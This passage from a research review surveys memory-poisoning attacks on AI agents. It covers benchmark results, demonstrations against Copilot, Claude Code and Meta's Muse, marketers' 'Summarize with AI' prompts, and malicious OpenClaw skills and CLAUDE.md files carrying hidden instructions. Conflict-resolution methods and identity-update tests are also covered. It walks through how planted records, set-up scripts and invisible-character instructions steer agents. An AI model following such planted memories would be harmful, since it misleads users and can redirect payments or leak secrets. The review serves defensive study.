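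Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases covering these classes in everyday work such as email, files and calendars. They ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "written" is the share of attempts in which the false content was stored, and "followed" is the share of those in which it then shaped the agent's behaviour in a new session. (The researchers call the second figure retrieval success, but it measures use.) The "both" columns give the product of the two, which is the share of all attempts in which both steps happened.

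| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | Followed | Both | Hermes: written | Followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command tied to the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
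| False record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| False procedure | Not applicable | | | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

On OpenClaw, a command tied to the user's reply gets into memory almost four times as often as a direct command, but the two change later behaviour about equally often. Hermes is much easier to poison throughout. It saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, so a planted record can do harm without the agent searching for it. Dash and colleagues describe OpenClaw as looking in memory only when the agent decides to search. An installation that loads its main memory file automatically, as OpenClaw's documentation describes for private sessions, might be more vulnerable than these figures suggest.

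Prompt-injection detectors help only partly, because they look for text that contains commands. A paragraph that describes typing one's password into an outside site as normal office practice contains none. It resembles ordinary documentation, and the detector lacks the information about the office needed to recognise it as false. The best of four detectors, PromptArmor, caught 84.4% of attacks that contain commands or repetition but only 42.5% of those that rely on plausible statements, records and procedures. Another detector, PIGuard, still caught only 46.7% of the plausible kind after being retrained on examples of memory poisoning.

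All of these results come from one model. In the email, chat and web tasks, the researchers labelled the hostile text as untrusted before giving it to the model. A real assistant would see the text without that label, which would probably make the assistant easier to fool.

### Tool results

When an agent looks up a bank transfer or searches a calendar, the tool's output enters its context like any document. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues add one hostile passage to one such output, then let the agent continue without further interference. The benchmark contains 155 task sequences, some as long as 60 sessions, in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat.

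When GPT-5.6 Luna was the agent and the sequence contained only one kind of work, four of the five memory systems stored some form of the passage in at least about 98% of runs. Mem0, which uses a model to extract separate facts, stored it in 61%. The systems differed much more in what they later retrieved. A-MEM returned poisoned content for 90% of later tasks and Graphiti for 33%. In one banking run, Graphiti saved the passage word for word, but its search returns short statements of how things are related, and those statements didn't include the passage.

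Even when the agent retrieved the planted content, it usually did not act on it. About one retrieval in four led to the behaviour the attacker wanted in four of the systems, and about one in seven did in Mem0. The attack therefore affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system. After the researchers tuned the passage separately for each memory system, the range rose to 9% to 46%. The attack was less effective under harder conditions. When the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations, it affected no more than about 5% of later tasks in any system.

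False content also multiplies. An agent that acts on a planted preference may write a new memory of doing so, leaving two records where the attacker planted one. In A-MEM, the share of poisoned retrievals that included such later copies rose from about 40% to 63% when the researchers tuned the passage. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories can make an instruction look like established practice. An agent that reads them this way is misled by false corroboration, counting several records as independent support when they all derive from one source. For the invoice assistant, "the user told me to use the new account" and "I used the new account in April, as the user wants" might look like two pieces of evidence, although the second exists only because of the first.

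### Images

Some assistants remember pictures as well as text. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) shows that an attacker can falsify such a memory by altering only the pixels of an image the user shares. The method, Lucid, makes changes too small for a person to notice but large enough to change how image-reading models represent the picture. The attacker cannot change the user's words or see any part of the victim's system, but might reach the image through a compromised image host or a faulty software component between the camera and the assistant.

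The researchers describe two ways an altered photograph can corrupt an agent's memory. If the user has already described her lunch in words and the photograph suggests something else, the agent misremembers a real event. If the photograph introduces a new subject, nothing in memory can contradict it, and the agent remembers something that never happened. In their example, the agent remembers a meal as safe when it contained an allergen.

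Across five memory systems with GPT-4o as the model, the reported success rates are 61.6% for distorting real events and 58.4% for planting new ones. The two rates measure different things. For planted events, success means the agent's answer contains the false claim. The published rates are all consistent with 16 test questions per memory system, which would mean a single answer changes a system's score by about six points.

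For distorted events, an attack counts as successful if the answer resembles the attacker's target image. In all five systems, the success rate equals 0.889 times the rate at which the software retrieved the altered image, which suggests that it mainly reflects retrieval. The share of correct answers fell much less, by about 17 percentage points, because the systems could still answer many questions from the text of the conversation.

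Bouzidi and colleagues ask the agent about its remembered past and check its answers, which most work on planted memories does not do. The other experiments described here mostly test whether the agent later acts or speaks as the attacker wants, and an agent can do that without ever saying that the false episode happened.

### Experiences and the lessons drawn from them

Agents that learn from experience keep records of past tasks and imitate the ones that went well. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) exploits this by planting records of successful work that never happened. The attack needs no trigger, because any similar task can retrieve the record. According to *MemPoison*, however, the attack assumes that the agent saves everything it receives. The false task records in MPBench work the same way but face a more selective memory, which explains some of the gap between OpenClaw and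 Hermes.

A planted success is a false episode in the plainest sense, because the agent comes to believe that it did something. An attacker may not need falsehood at all, though. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, compare five ways of interfering with how an agent turns experience into a lasting rule. Applied to the invoice assistant, they would look like this:

- Content: someone writes the rule "skip the confirmation call when account details change" directly into memory.
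- Evidence: someone replaces part of the assistant's history with invented cases in which skipping the call went well.
- Scope: every case is real, but all of them involve one long-standing customer, and the assistant applies the lesson to everyone.
- Selection: every case is real, but the store keeps those in which skipping the call did no harm and drops those in which the call caught a fraud.
- Path: the store keeps all the cases, but the assistant digests them in an order that leads it to the wrong rule.

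The benchmark contains 1,016 scenarios, each with a clean and a manipulated version. Pan and colleagues count only questions that a model answers correctly both without memory and with the clean memory. They then measure how often the manipulated memory makes the model switch to the answer the manipulation favours. Averaged over the five methods, this happened in 35.2% of multiple-choice questions for Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of six models, and in 84.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

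Claude Sonnet 5 withstood false records fairly well, scoring 20.4% for planted rules and 19.1% for invented evidence (higher is worse). It did much worse when every record was true, scoring 46.9% for misleading scope and 52.4% for selective retention. The gap shows that checking whether each record is true leaves much unprotected, though it isn't a precise measure because each method has its own set of questions.

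Further tests support this. DeepSeek V4 Flash behaved correctly on 28.8% of the selection questions when it learned from the biased subset, and on 96.2% when it learned from all available cases. In the order test, it behaved correctly 42.1% of the time with the harmful order and 77.5% with random orders of the same cases.

This is a problem for the safeguards discussed in the previous section. The rule against promotion prevents an unverified email from being treated as something the user said, but it would let all of these cases through, since each is authentic and correctly attributed. The assistant's generalization from them is false. If asked why it no longer makes confirmation calls, the assistant could cite only real events and still give a misleading account of its experience.

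It is less clear who could carry out these manipulations. An outsider might steer an assistant towards one kind of case, but choosing which memories it keeps or the order in which it processes them normally requires control of the software. Pan and colleagues say that their rates measure how susceptible an agent is after the interference, not how often attackers could achieve it. Selective retention can also happen without an attacker, if a summariser keeps successes more often than failures.

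### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

These figures don't show that the MemPoison attack, at up to 99%, is worse than Lucid, at around 60%, or that MemoryDojo's 21% is a minor problem. The next table shows why.

| Work | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Out of which cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Text in a document the user shares | The model stores the false memory; later, the memory shapes its behaviour | All documents; then only cases with the memory in context |
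| Dash and colleagues | Outside text the agent reads during a task | The false content is in the store; later, the agent follows it | All attempts; then only successful writes |
| *MemPoison* | A conversation turn, plus a trigger in the later question | The answer follows the planted content | Questions that contain the trigger |
| Bouzidi and colleagues | The pixels of a shared image | The answer resembles the target image, or repeats the false claim | Questions aimed at the altered memory |
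| Pan and colleagues | The stored rule, or the experiences behind it and how the agent digests them | The agent chooses the answer the manipulation favours | Questions it otherwise gets right |
| Yang and colleagues | A passage added to one tool result | The agent does what the attacker wants in a later task | All later tasks, or all runs |

The attackers have very different powers. In MemPoison, the attacker also needs a trigger phrase to appear in the victim's later question, either because the victim happens to use it or because it is hidden in something the agent reads. The experiments assume that it appears. In MemoryDojo, the attacker adds one passage and waits for whatever task comes next. An attack that only requires publishing a web page may be more worrying than one that requires a powerful attacker, even if it succeeds less often.

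The choice of cases matters just as much. MemoryDojo's result for A-MEM with the untuned passage can correctly be reported as 99% (the system stored something from the passage), 90% (it returned poisoned content for a later task), 21% (the agent did what the attacker wanted in a later task) or 46% (it did so at least once in a run).

Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the attacker, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed. For example, Hermes was easier to poison than OpenClaw in MPBench, at least with the one model tested. Even these comparisons have limits. Pan and colleagues point out that their results don't rank models by safety, because they score each model only on the questions it could already answer, so models in the same column face different sets of questions.

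## Memory attacks on deployed assistants

Outside research, the best-documented use of memory poisoning is advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to make AI assistants remember them as sources to trust or recommend, a practice it named AI Recommendation Poisoning. These companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages that links to the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company, for example as an authority on its subject.

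Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included finance, health and legal services. All were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Most of the prompts Microsoft published are instructions to treat the company as a good source, but the most aggressive insert whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools such as CiteMET generate the buttons and are marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

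The 50 prompts are attempts. Microsoft does not report how many assistants stored the planted line or whether any answer changed as a result, only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. But there may be many more such prompts, because the count covers only links that appeared in email and the buttons are mostly on web pages.

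This route gets around labeling each text by the channel it came through, a safeguard that looked fairly solid earlier. The planted request arrives in the user's own message, so software would label it as her words. A rule like *DyadMem*'s, which accepts facts only from the user's statements, would let it through. If the user clicked such a button on an accounting firm's article, her assistant could record that she trusts the firm on payments, even though she didn't write the message and may not have read it.

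A planted record that tells an assistant to trust a site can also help a second attacker. Microsoft points out that many of these sites have comment sections, and the assistant may also trust comments that strangers post.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Researchers have planted memories in commercial assistants to show that it can be done. By August 2026, they had done so with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. In a June post on Copilot's memory, Microsoft (2026) credits Johann Rehberger with first finding one such weakness, delayed tool invocation. An attacker hides an instruction in a shared document, and the assistant reads it without acting. Days later, an unrelated message from the user triggers the instruction, and the assistant changes its memory. By then, the user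 has little reason to connect the change with the document.

Cisco's researchers have described a demonstration on Claude Code in more detail. They call it MemoryTrap in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for a software-security organisation. The attack begins when a user asks Claude Code to set up a project from an untrusted source. Claude Code offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user agrees. Installation can run a set-up script, which is an ordinary feature of the package manager npm. In the test by Cisco, the script made three changes:

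- It overwrote the MEMORY.md file of every project on the computer.
- It changed Claude Code's global settings so that a command ran before every prompt and added its output to the context.
- It changed the user's command-line settings so that automatic memory came back on at each launch, even if she had disabled it.

Together, these changes carried the planted text into every project and session, even after a reboot. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each answer with a set phrase, and Claude Code followed it on every prompt. They then planted false security practices and asked where to store an API key, a secret code that gives access to an online service. Claude Code recommended putting the key in a source file that would be saved with the project's shared code, and gave no warning.

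A script running with the user's permissions, rather than the model, rewrote the files. The attack therefore breaks the assumption, common in the laboratory studies, that the host computer is safe.

In Cisco's test, the planted text spread between sessions and projects on one computer. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, one of the researchers, warns that a poisoned memory could also pass into another user's conversation or to a subagent, a helper that the main agent gives part of its work. This is plausible wherever agents share context, but he gives no measurements, and Cisco's write-up doesn't demonstrate it.

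Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code by removing user memories from the system prompt, so they no longer have the same authority as the model's core instructions. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem. But Claude Code still loads its memory index at the start of each conversation, so a false record can reach the model.

Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, including any script that runs as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. There is a good argument for this policy, since a hostile script on the user's computer can do worse than edit notes. But the policy doesn't help the agent detect that someone other than the user has rewritten its memory.

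Researchers at the security firm NebuSec gained similar control over Meta's assistant Muse, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*. They had Muse export a malicious web page as a document, which let them run code inside the assistant's environment and alter its stored memories and conversation history. An agent may check a doubtful memory against the original conversation, but an attacker who rewrites both can make them agree. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published them, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited them.

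Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, from the security vendor Forcepoint, gives a travel-assistant example that is much weaker evidence. In it, a web page contains hidden text naming a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant stores this as a fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant sends her to the fake company.

Faizan illustrates the idea with a small program that contains no language model and tests no real product. The program finds "memories" by searching for phrases that match the planted text, then retrieves any memory containing one of a few travel-related words, whatever the user asked. The undefended version is therefore designed in a way that guarantees the attack succeeds. Faizan calls it a concept rather than a full attack. It makes the steps easy to follow, but it is not evidence that the page would work against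 a real assistant.

### Tampering with files that load at startup

Some of the clearest tampering with identity records involves OpenClaw's skills, add-on packages of instructions and code that anyone can publish. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a skill called devinism, billed as "the first AI religion" and a "benign memetic virus". Its installer adds reminders to SOUL.md and to AGENTS.md, a file of working rules that OpenClaw also loads automatically. Deleting the skill may leave the added lines behind.

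VirusTotal gives no count of affected agents. The installer discloses what it does, and users are told to run it themselves, so some may have wanted the change. But a less candid publisher could use the same method to weaken a safeguard, for example by adding a line telling the invoice assistant that it doesn't need to confirm new payment details.

Another skill, wake-up, installs a file called HEARTBEAT.md and tells the agent to process it every four hours. This keeps the agent in contact with an outside server that can send new instructions. The skill also urges the agent to recruit others. VirusTotal thinks it looks like an art project or a social experiment, but *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, lists it among 49 that are likely malicious and describes it as poisoning the agent's memory.

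A persona file can also instruct the agent to change the file itself. ClawSouls' *Your Agent's Identity File Is a Security Surface* reports finding a self-modifying trading persona on the company's own marketplace. Such a file might tell the agent to "learn" by rewriting its instructions after each session. This removes any limit on what the agent may become, even though the instruction sounds harmless. The company is the only source for this case and has an interest in the subject.

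Attackers have also stolen these files. *IDENTITY THEFT 2.0* (Rekt News, 2026) reports that on 13 February 2026, malware copied an OpenClaw user's identity and memory files, along with a token that unlocks remote access. The malware stole the files rather than tampering with them, but someone who has read an agent's memory knows what kind of false record would fit in.

Attackers have also targeted the standing instructions in CLAUDE.md, which are neither an identity record nor a memory of past events. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) documents a late-February campaign against at least seven targets by an account that calls itself an autonomous security research agent. In one case, the attacker proposed a change that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions for an AI code reviewer to make unauthorised edits and post a false approval.

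The reviewer, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, loaded the file, recognised the attack and refused to follow the instructions. It refused again when the attacker disguised them as review guidelines. Limits on the reviewer's tools would have blocked the edits anyway, but they allowed it to post comments. If the project had accepted the replacement file, every later Claude Code session there would have loaded it.

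Another campaign, TrapDoor, tried to reach developers through more than 34 malicious software packages. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports that the campaign planted altered CLAUDE.md files and similar files for the coding assistant Cursor. These files contained instructions in invisible characters, meant to make the assistants search for data and send it out.

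### How widely attackers use the technique

In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most examples come from researchers (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). Microsoft, however, had suggested in February that the technique was already widespread.

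Microsoft and Kasabji are mostly talking about different groups. The 31 companies Microsoft reported on were promoting themselves, and Microsoft says they were not threat actors. Kasabji is probably right about criminals, at least on the public record. TrapDoor and hackerbot-claw targeted instruction files, and neither case involved a false statement about what a user had said or done. No case reported here matches the invoice fraud, in which a planted memory redirects a payment.

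The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. Microsoft notes that users may not realise someone has manipulated their assistant or know how to check. If a planted record misdirected an invoice payment weeks after the user opened the malicious document, investigators could easily log it as ordinary payment fraud and never look at the assistant's memory.

There is also little reason to think that difficulty holds criminals back. Marketers can plant their requests with a free plugin, and live chat services stored most of the hand-picked false memories that Pulipaka and colleagues tried. Criminals may have easier ways to make money for now.

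### What vendors have changed

Microsoft now checks what Copilot writes to memory. Classifiers remove hostile instructions before anything is saved. For explicit memory writes, a second check is designed to compare the action with what the user intended. The second check should help against instructions hidden in a document, but it may help less against a "Summarize with AI" link, because the request to remember something arrives as the user's own message.

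Copilot also records each memory update in the organisation's audit logs, so security staff can investigate changes. Microsoft eventually wants these logs to show where a memory came from and how it affected later answers. In February, Microsoft said it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours, which is encouraging, but it has published no figures on how many planted memories its checks catch or miss.

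ClawHub, the public store for OpenClaw skills, added two scanners after the findings of February 2026. The security research team Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the store had not blocked between February and May, including one with a file size inflated beyond the scanners' limits. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them. Scanning for malicious code can also miss identity tampering, because a harmful line in SOUL.md can be plain English. VirusTotal recommends making such files read-only by default, monitoring them for changes and reviewing edits as carefully as code.

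These changes mostly concern new content. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic describes a way to find false records that were already in memory when the fixes arrived. Microsoft advises users to open the list of saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. This is sensible after a user clicks a suspicious link, but someone with a year of saved memories will also have forgotten creating many of the genuine ones.

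## Contradictory testimony and authorised correction

A user who reads through her assistant's memories may find two that disagree. Suppose a record from January lists her old account as the one for invoices, while the record of 3 March lists a new one. At least four sequences of events could have produced this pair.

| What happened | Right account for invoices | What the store should keep |
|---|---|---|
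| A lie: a fraudster wrote that she had changed accounts | The old one | The old account, and a note of who claimed otherwise |
| An honest mistake: she opened a new account, never moved her invoicing to it, and told the assistant that she had | The old one | The old account, and her statement as something she said |
| A real change: she moved her invoicing on 3 March | The old one before 3 March, the new one since | Both accounts, with dates |
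| Two different things: the new account is for rent from a tenant | The old one | Both accounts, with the purpose of each |

The old account is still right in three of the four cases, but the assistant should respond differently to each. If the sender lied, it should doubt everything else from that sender. If the user reported a change too early, that is no reason to stop trusting her. The new record should replace the old one only if the account really changed, and even then the old account was correct for the February invoices. If the accounts serve different purposes, the records don't conflict, and deleting either one would lose accurate information.

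### Newest, most frequent or most authoritative

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to keep the newest record. This works after a real change, but it lets whoever writes last decide the outcome. If the user corrects the fraudster's line on Monday, he can undo the correction by sending another email on Tuesday. The newest record may also describe an older event. Suppose she switched to the new account in March and back to the old one in May. If in June her bookkeeper forwards a note about the March change, that note will be the newest record but already out of date.

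A majority rule picks the account that appears in the most records. An agent using this rule is slow to accept a real change, since one instruction on 3 March has to outweigh a year of invoices naming the old account. It will also readily accept a lie that it has copied into several notes. If the two accounts serve different purposes, the count doesn't show which one to use.

Ranking sources by authority does better at first, because the user outranks a stranger's email. But authority depends on the subject. The user decides which account to use, while her bank is a better source for its number. If she mistypes a digit and the assistant ranks her above the bank's letter, the payment goes to the wrong account. The ranking also fails when an outsider can insert text into the highest-ranked channel, as the marketers did with links that put their words into the user's message. Nor can it resolve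 a contradiction between two of the user's own statements.

### When several records count as one

A majority might still be worth something if the agent counted sources instead of records. He and Yu define what that requires in *Stored Is Not Supported*. They arrange the agent's records in a provenance graph, with an arrow to each record from everything it depends on. A root is an item with no incoming arrows, such as a signed message or an imported document. Roots(u) is the set of roots the software reaches by following the arrows back from record u, counting only those that the operator's policy recognises. Two records u and v are independent if:

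Roots(u) ≠ ∅, Roots(v) ≠ ∅ and Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅

Each record must have at least one recognised root, and the two must share none. This rules out the false corroboration described earlier, in which the assistant's note about using the new account in April seemed to support its note that the user had asked for it. The April note was derived from the note about the request, so if that note came from a planted email, the email is a root of both. A phone call in which the user confirms the change would have a separate root.

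The definition is deliberately strict, since two records that share one minor source fail it even if the rest of their evidence is separate. It can also be too lenient, because the graph contains only the copying that the software recorded. If the assistant tells the bookkeeper about the new account and she later writes "yes, she has moved to the new account", her email enters the graph as a new root, even though she is only repeating the assistant. One fraudster with two email addresses also looks like two sources.

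Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose the assistant starts with a 5% probability that the user has really changed accounts, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that each report of a change is four times as likely to arrive if the change is real as if it isn't. This figure is the report's likelihood ratio. For three independent reports:

(1/19) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/19 ≈ 3.37

Odds of 3.37 to 1 are a probability of about 77%. If the second and third reports merely copy the first, they would have arrived whether or not the change was real, so their likelihood ratio is 1:

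(1/19) × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4/19 ≈ 0.21

This is a probability of about 17%, the same as after one report. An agent that mistakes the copies for independent reports would think the change probable when it is still unlikely. Many real cases fall between pure copies and fully independent reports. If the bookkeeper would sometimes have noticed an error before passing the news on, her report might have a ratio of 1.5. The original report and two such reports would then give a probability of about 32%.

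At 77%, the assistant would still have nearly a one in four chance of paying a stranger. It would need five independent reports of this quality to pass 95%. A single call to the user on a number it already trusts could also get it past 95% if the ratio for that call were 400. A ratio of 4 is generous for an email, because fraudsters send such messages when no change has taken place. If anyone could have forged the message, its ratio may be close to 1.

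### Belief revision and the success postulate

The idea that the newest information wins also has a place in logic. The best-known theory of belief revision is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes how an ideally rational agent should change a consistent set of beliefs when it learns something new. Let K be the set of beliefs, φ the new information and K * φ the beliefs after revision. The success postulate is:

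φ ∈ K * φ

One postulate requires the agent always to believe the new information, φ, after revision. Another requires the revised beliefs to be consistent unless φ contradicts itself. If the assistant believes that all invoices go to the old account and φ puts them all on the new one, it must give up the old belief. Most of the theory concerns what else to give up and how to give up as little as possible.

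An agent under attack cannot safely apply the success postulate to all text that reaches its memory. If it did, anyone who could get a sentence into that memory could change its beliefs, and one contradictory line would override a year of consistent invoices. This problem doesn't arise in AGM, which assumes that the agent has already decided to accept φ. A persistent agent has to make that decision itself, usually about text whose author it can't identify.

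Non-prioritised revision drops the success postulate, so new information no longer wins automatically. In one version, credibility-limited revision, the agent has a set C of claims that it is willing to accept:

K ∘ φ = K * φ if φ is in C

K ∘ φ = K otherwise

The agent either revises its beliefs as AGM prescribes or leaves them unchanged. In selective revision, it can accept part of the new information and reject the rest. Semi-revision first adds the new claim, then removes whatever is necessary to restore consistency, which may be the new claim itself.

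An agent can also err by discarding the reports it rejects. In the example above, a single report raises the probability of a change to only 17%, so a cautious assistant would reject it. If the assistant also forgets the report, it will assess the second and third reports from 5% again and never reach the 77% that three independent reports would give together. Separating assertion from fact, as described earlier, avoids this because the assistant keeps the rejected report as something the sender said and can reconsider it when more evidence arrives.

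Logicians also distinguish revision, which corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same, from update, which adjusts beliefs to a world that has changed. This distinction, which Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon set out in 1991, separates the user's honest mistake from her real change of account. The agent needs evidence about sources, dates and purposes to determine which of the two it is facing and what belongs in C, because the formulas don't specify either.

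### How memory agents handle conflicts

Current memory systems handle conflicts poorly, even when the test has a definite answer. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, simulated 12 users, each with about 52 monthly conversations, and inserted three kinds of conflict:

- A fact about the user changes, such as where she lives.
- A fact that cannot change, such as her birthplace, is followed at least ten sessions later by a false statement about it.
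- Two preferences are both true, but under different conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

They tested six memory systems, and those that needed a model all used the same small GPT-5 model. The table gives the share of questions each system answered correctly. The last column gives the share of false-statement cases in which the system detected that its records contradicted each other.

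| Memory system | Real change | Later false statement | Different conditions | Contradiction recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% | 25% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% | 21% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% | 20% |
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% | 24% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% | 15% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% | 7% |

LangMem is best at following real changes and among the worst at keeping a correct fact that someone later misstates, as one would expect of a system that favours the newest record. Memobase often gives the right answer after a false statement but almost never detects the contradiction, so it could rarely warn the user.

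A system can retrieve the right record and still answer incorrectly. LangMem had the correct memory among its top three results for 78% of the questions about real changes, but answered only 50% correctly.

The figures for false statements need some caution because Tao and colleagues always make the earlier statement the true one, so a rule of keeping the oldest record would do very well. In practice, a user may give her birthplace wrongly at first and correct it later. Unless the conversation contains a clue, the best response to two incompatible birthplaces is to ask which is right, and a test with one correct answer doesn't reward asking. The benchmark also doesn't separate lies from honest mistakes.

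*STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 conflicts and 1,200 questions, found that models may recognise that a memory is outdated and still fail to apply the new one. Questions worded as if the old fact were still true also easily misled them. For example, an assistant might know that the user has changed accounts and still comply with the request "Remind my customers to keep paying into the usual account." Models found it especially hard to handle changes that made other memories obsolete.

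*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the MemoryDojo team) takes the opposite approach to MemConflict. Its benchmark, TANGLE, has 541 cases in which the stored evidence does not settle the question. In some, the right choice depends on a circumstance the user doesn't mention. In others, the user has gone back and forth without deciding, or sources disagree and it is unclear which to trust. Two language models grade each reply from 0 to 4 on five abilities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the records.

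Even when given every relevant memory, none of the five models tested reached an average of 15 out of 20. Every model was weakest at asking for missing information. When the user had repeatedly changed position, the models scored about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness to the records but only about 0.7 for asking. Such an assistant would correctly recount that the user had switched accounts three times, then pick one without asking her.

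Yang and colleagues also tested the three simple rules. They tried newest wins on cases of going back and forth, the majority rule on cases that depend on circumstances, and a fixed ranking of sources on disagreements between sources. All three rules always gave one answer, which the grading was bound to penalise, so their low scores prove little. The vote counts are more informative. The majority rule produced a tie in 28.0% of its cases, and in 71.5% the margin was no more than one record, so adding or losing one record could change the result in most cases.

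As an alternative, the researchers had the model choose among six actions before writing its reply: commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a trial the user can reverse. The model was to choose the least cautious action the evidence justified and to be more careful where an error would be more serious. This made all three models tested better at matching their advice to the evidence. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro covered less of the relevant information, so its total score barely changed.

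An agent can only weigh a conflict that its memory has kept. When the researchers fed the conversations through four memory systems, Letta retained the complete conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. MemOS, which had the lowest rate, had the best average accuracy in MemConflict, where every question has one answer. The two benchmarks use different data, but the results suggest that a system can be good at producing single answers while losing the evidence that would cast doubt on them.

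*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) gives a system several streams of personal data that can disagree about the same behaviour, and measures whether the system abstains when it should.

### PAI-Bench: testing changes to an identity

Conflicts can also concern the agent's identity record. Someone may tell the agent that it has a new name, a different origin, or new priorities that put speed before confirming payment details. Zhao and Zhao built PAI-Bench to test whether agents accept such claims from authorised people and reject them from others.

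The benchmark has 16 invented identity profiles. Eight are fully synthetic, and each of the other eight combines traits of at least three dead public figures. Every profile faces the same 32 probes, or test conversations, which Zhao and Zhao ran on three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol:

16 profiles × 32 probes × 3 models = 1,536 responses

Each probe starts a new conversation, but changes to the stored identity carry over, so the probes can test a sequence of updates. First, a user sends a message falsely presented as an authorised change to the agent's priorities. Then a system message, which carries the operator's instructions, makes a real change. A user asks the agent to undo it, and finally a system message restores the original priorities. An agent that refused every change, or accepted every change, would handle only two of these four steps correctly.

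Another model, GPT-6 Astra, graded the answers. The table gives average grades as percentages, in the order Luna, Terra, Sol. The categories overlap, and the overall score is not their average.

| Ability | Synthetic profiles | Composite profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict resistance | 57.0 / 55.5 / 65.6 | 53.1 / 60.2 / 70.3 |
| Updates | 85.2 / 61.7 / 89.1 | 67.2 / 51.6 / 73.4 |
| Rollback | 79.0 / 69.6 / 89.3 | 78.1 / 79.5 / 85.3 |
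| Lineage | 87.5 / 78.1 / 78.1 | 83.6 / 82.8 / 75.8 |
| Recall | 75.9 / 71.4 / 77.7 | 79.9 / 77.7 / 79.0 |
| Behaviour | 56.2 / 56.8 / 79.7 | 65.6 / 55.7 / 83.3 |
| Retention over time | 83.8 / 70.3 / 92.8 | 74.1 / 71.6 / 86.2 |
| Overall | 75.2 / 66.0 / 85.2 | 72.7 / 66.5 / 81.6 |

Of the four probes that the published list assigns to conflict resistance, three are requests to breach someone's privacy, coerce someone or deceive someone. The low grades in this category therefore do not mean that false claims took over the agent's identity in 30% to 47% of attempts. All 144 answers to those three requests contained some form of refusal, yet Astra gave 28 of them zero, perhaps because the general grading rules also required particular wording. Without the separately published safety grades, the average for the remaining probe is between 56% and 78%. In that probe, a quoted message tries to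 rename the agent and change its parent, the identity it descends from. The probe also requires the agent to protect a secret and recommend a plan, so a low grade may be unrelated to the false name.

The grades for updates have a different weakness. Authorisation in PAI-Bench depends entirely on message role, that is, whether text arrives as a system message or a user message. An agent could do well by obeying system messages and ignoring user messages, without checking anyone's credentials. A real agent that trusted message role would be vulnerable to any false record that its software loaded into the system prompt, where Claude Code used to put its memories. The test software, not the agent, also wrote the authorised changes into the agent's stored identity.

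The choice of judge affects all these results. When Claude Opus 5 graded the same answers for the synthetic profiles, its overall average was 12.5 percentage points lower than Astra's, and the two gave identical grades in only 48.3% of cases. Astra also gave some credit to 78 of the 122 answers in which a required decision was missing or wrong. In one update test, the agent should have recommended a plan named East under its new priorities, but it recommended South. The benchmark's original judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave this answer 0.75 out of 1, and Claude gave it zero.

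As mentioned earlier, agents name their parent when asked directly but almost never in a self-portrait. Of all the findings, this one depends least on a judge. Only 14 of the 48 self-portraits included even the agent's own name, while 39 included the label of the software the agent was running in. An operator who wants to know whether someone has altered an agent's lineage should therefore ask the agent about it directly or read the identity record.

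### When resistance blocks a legitimate correction

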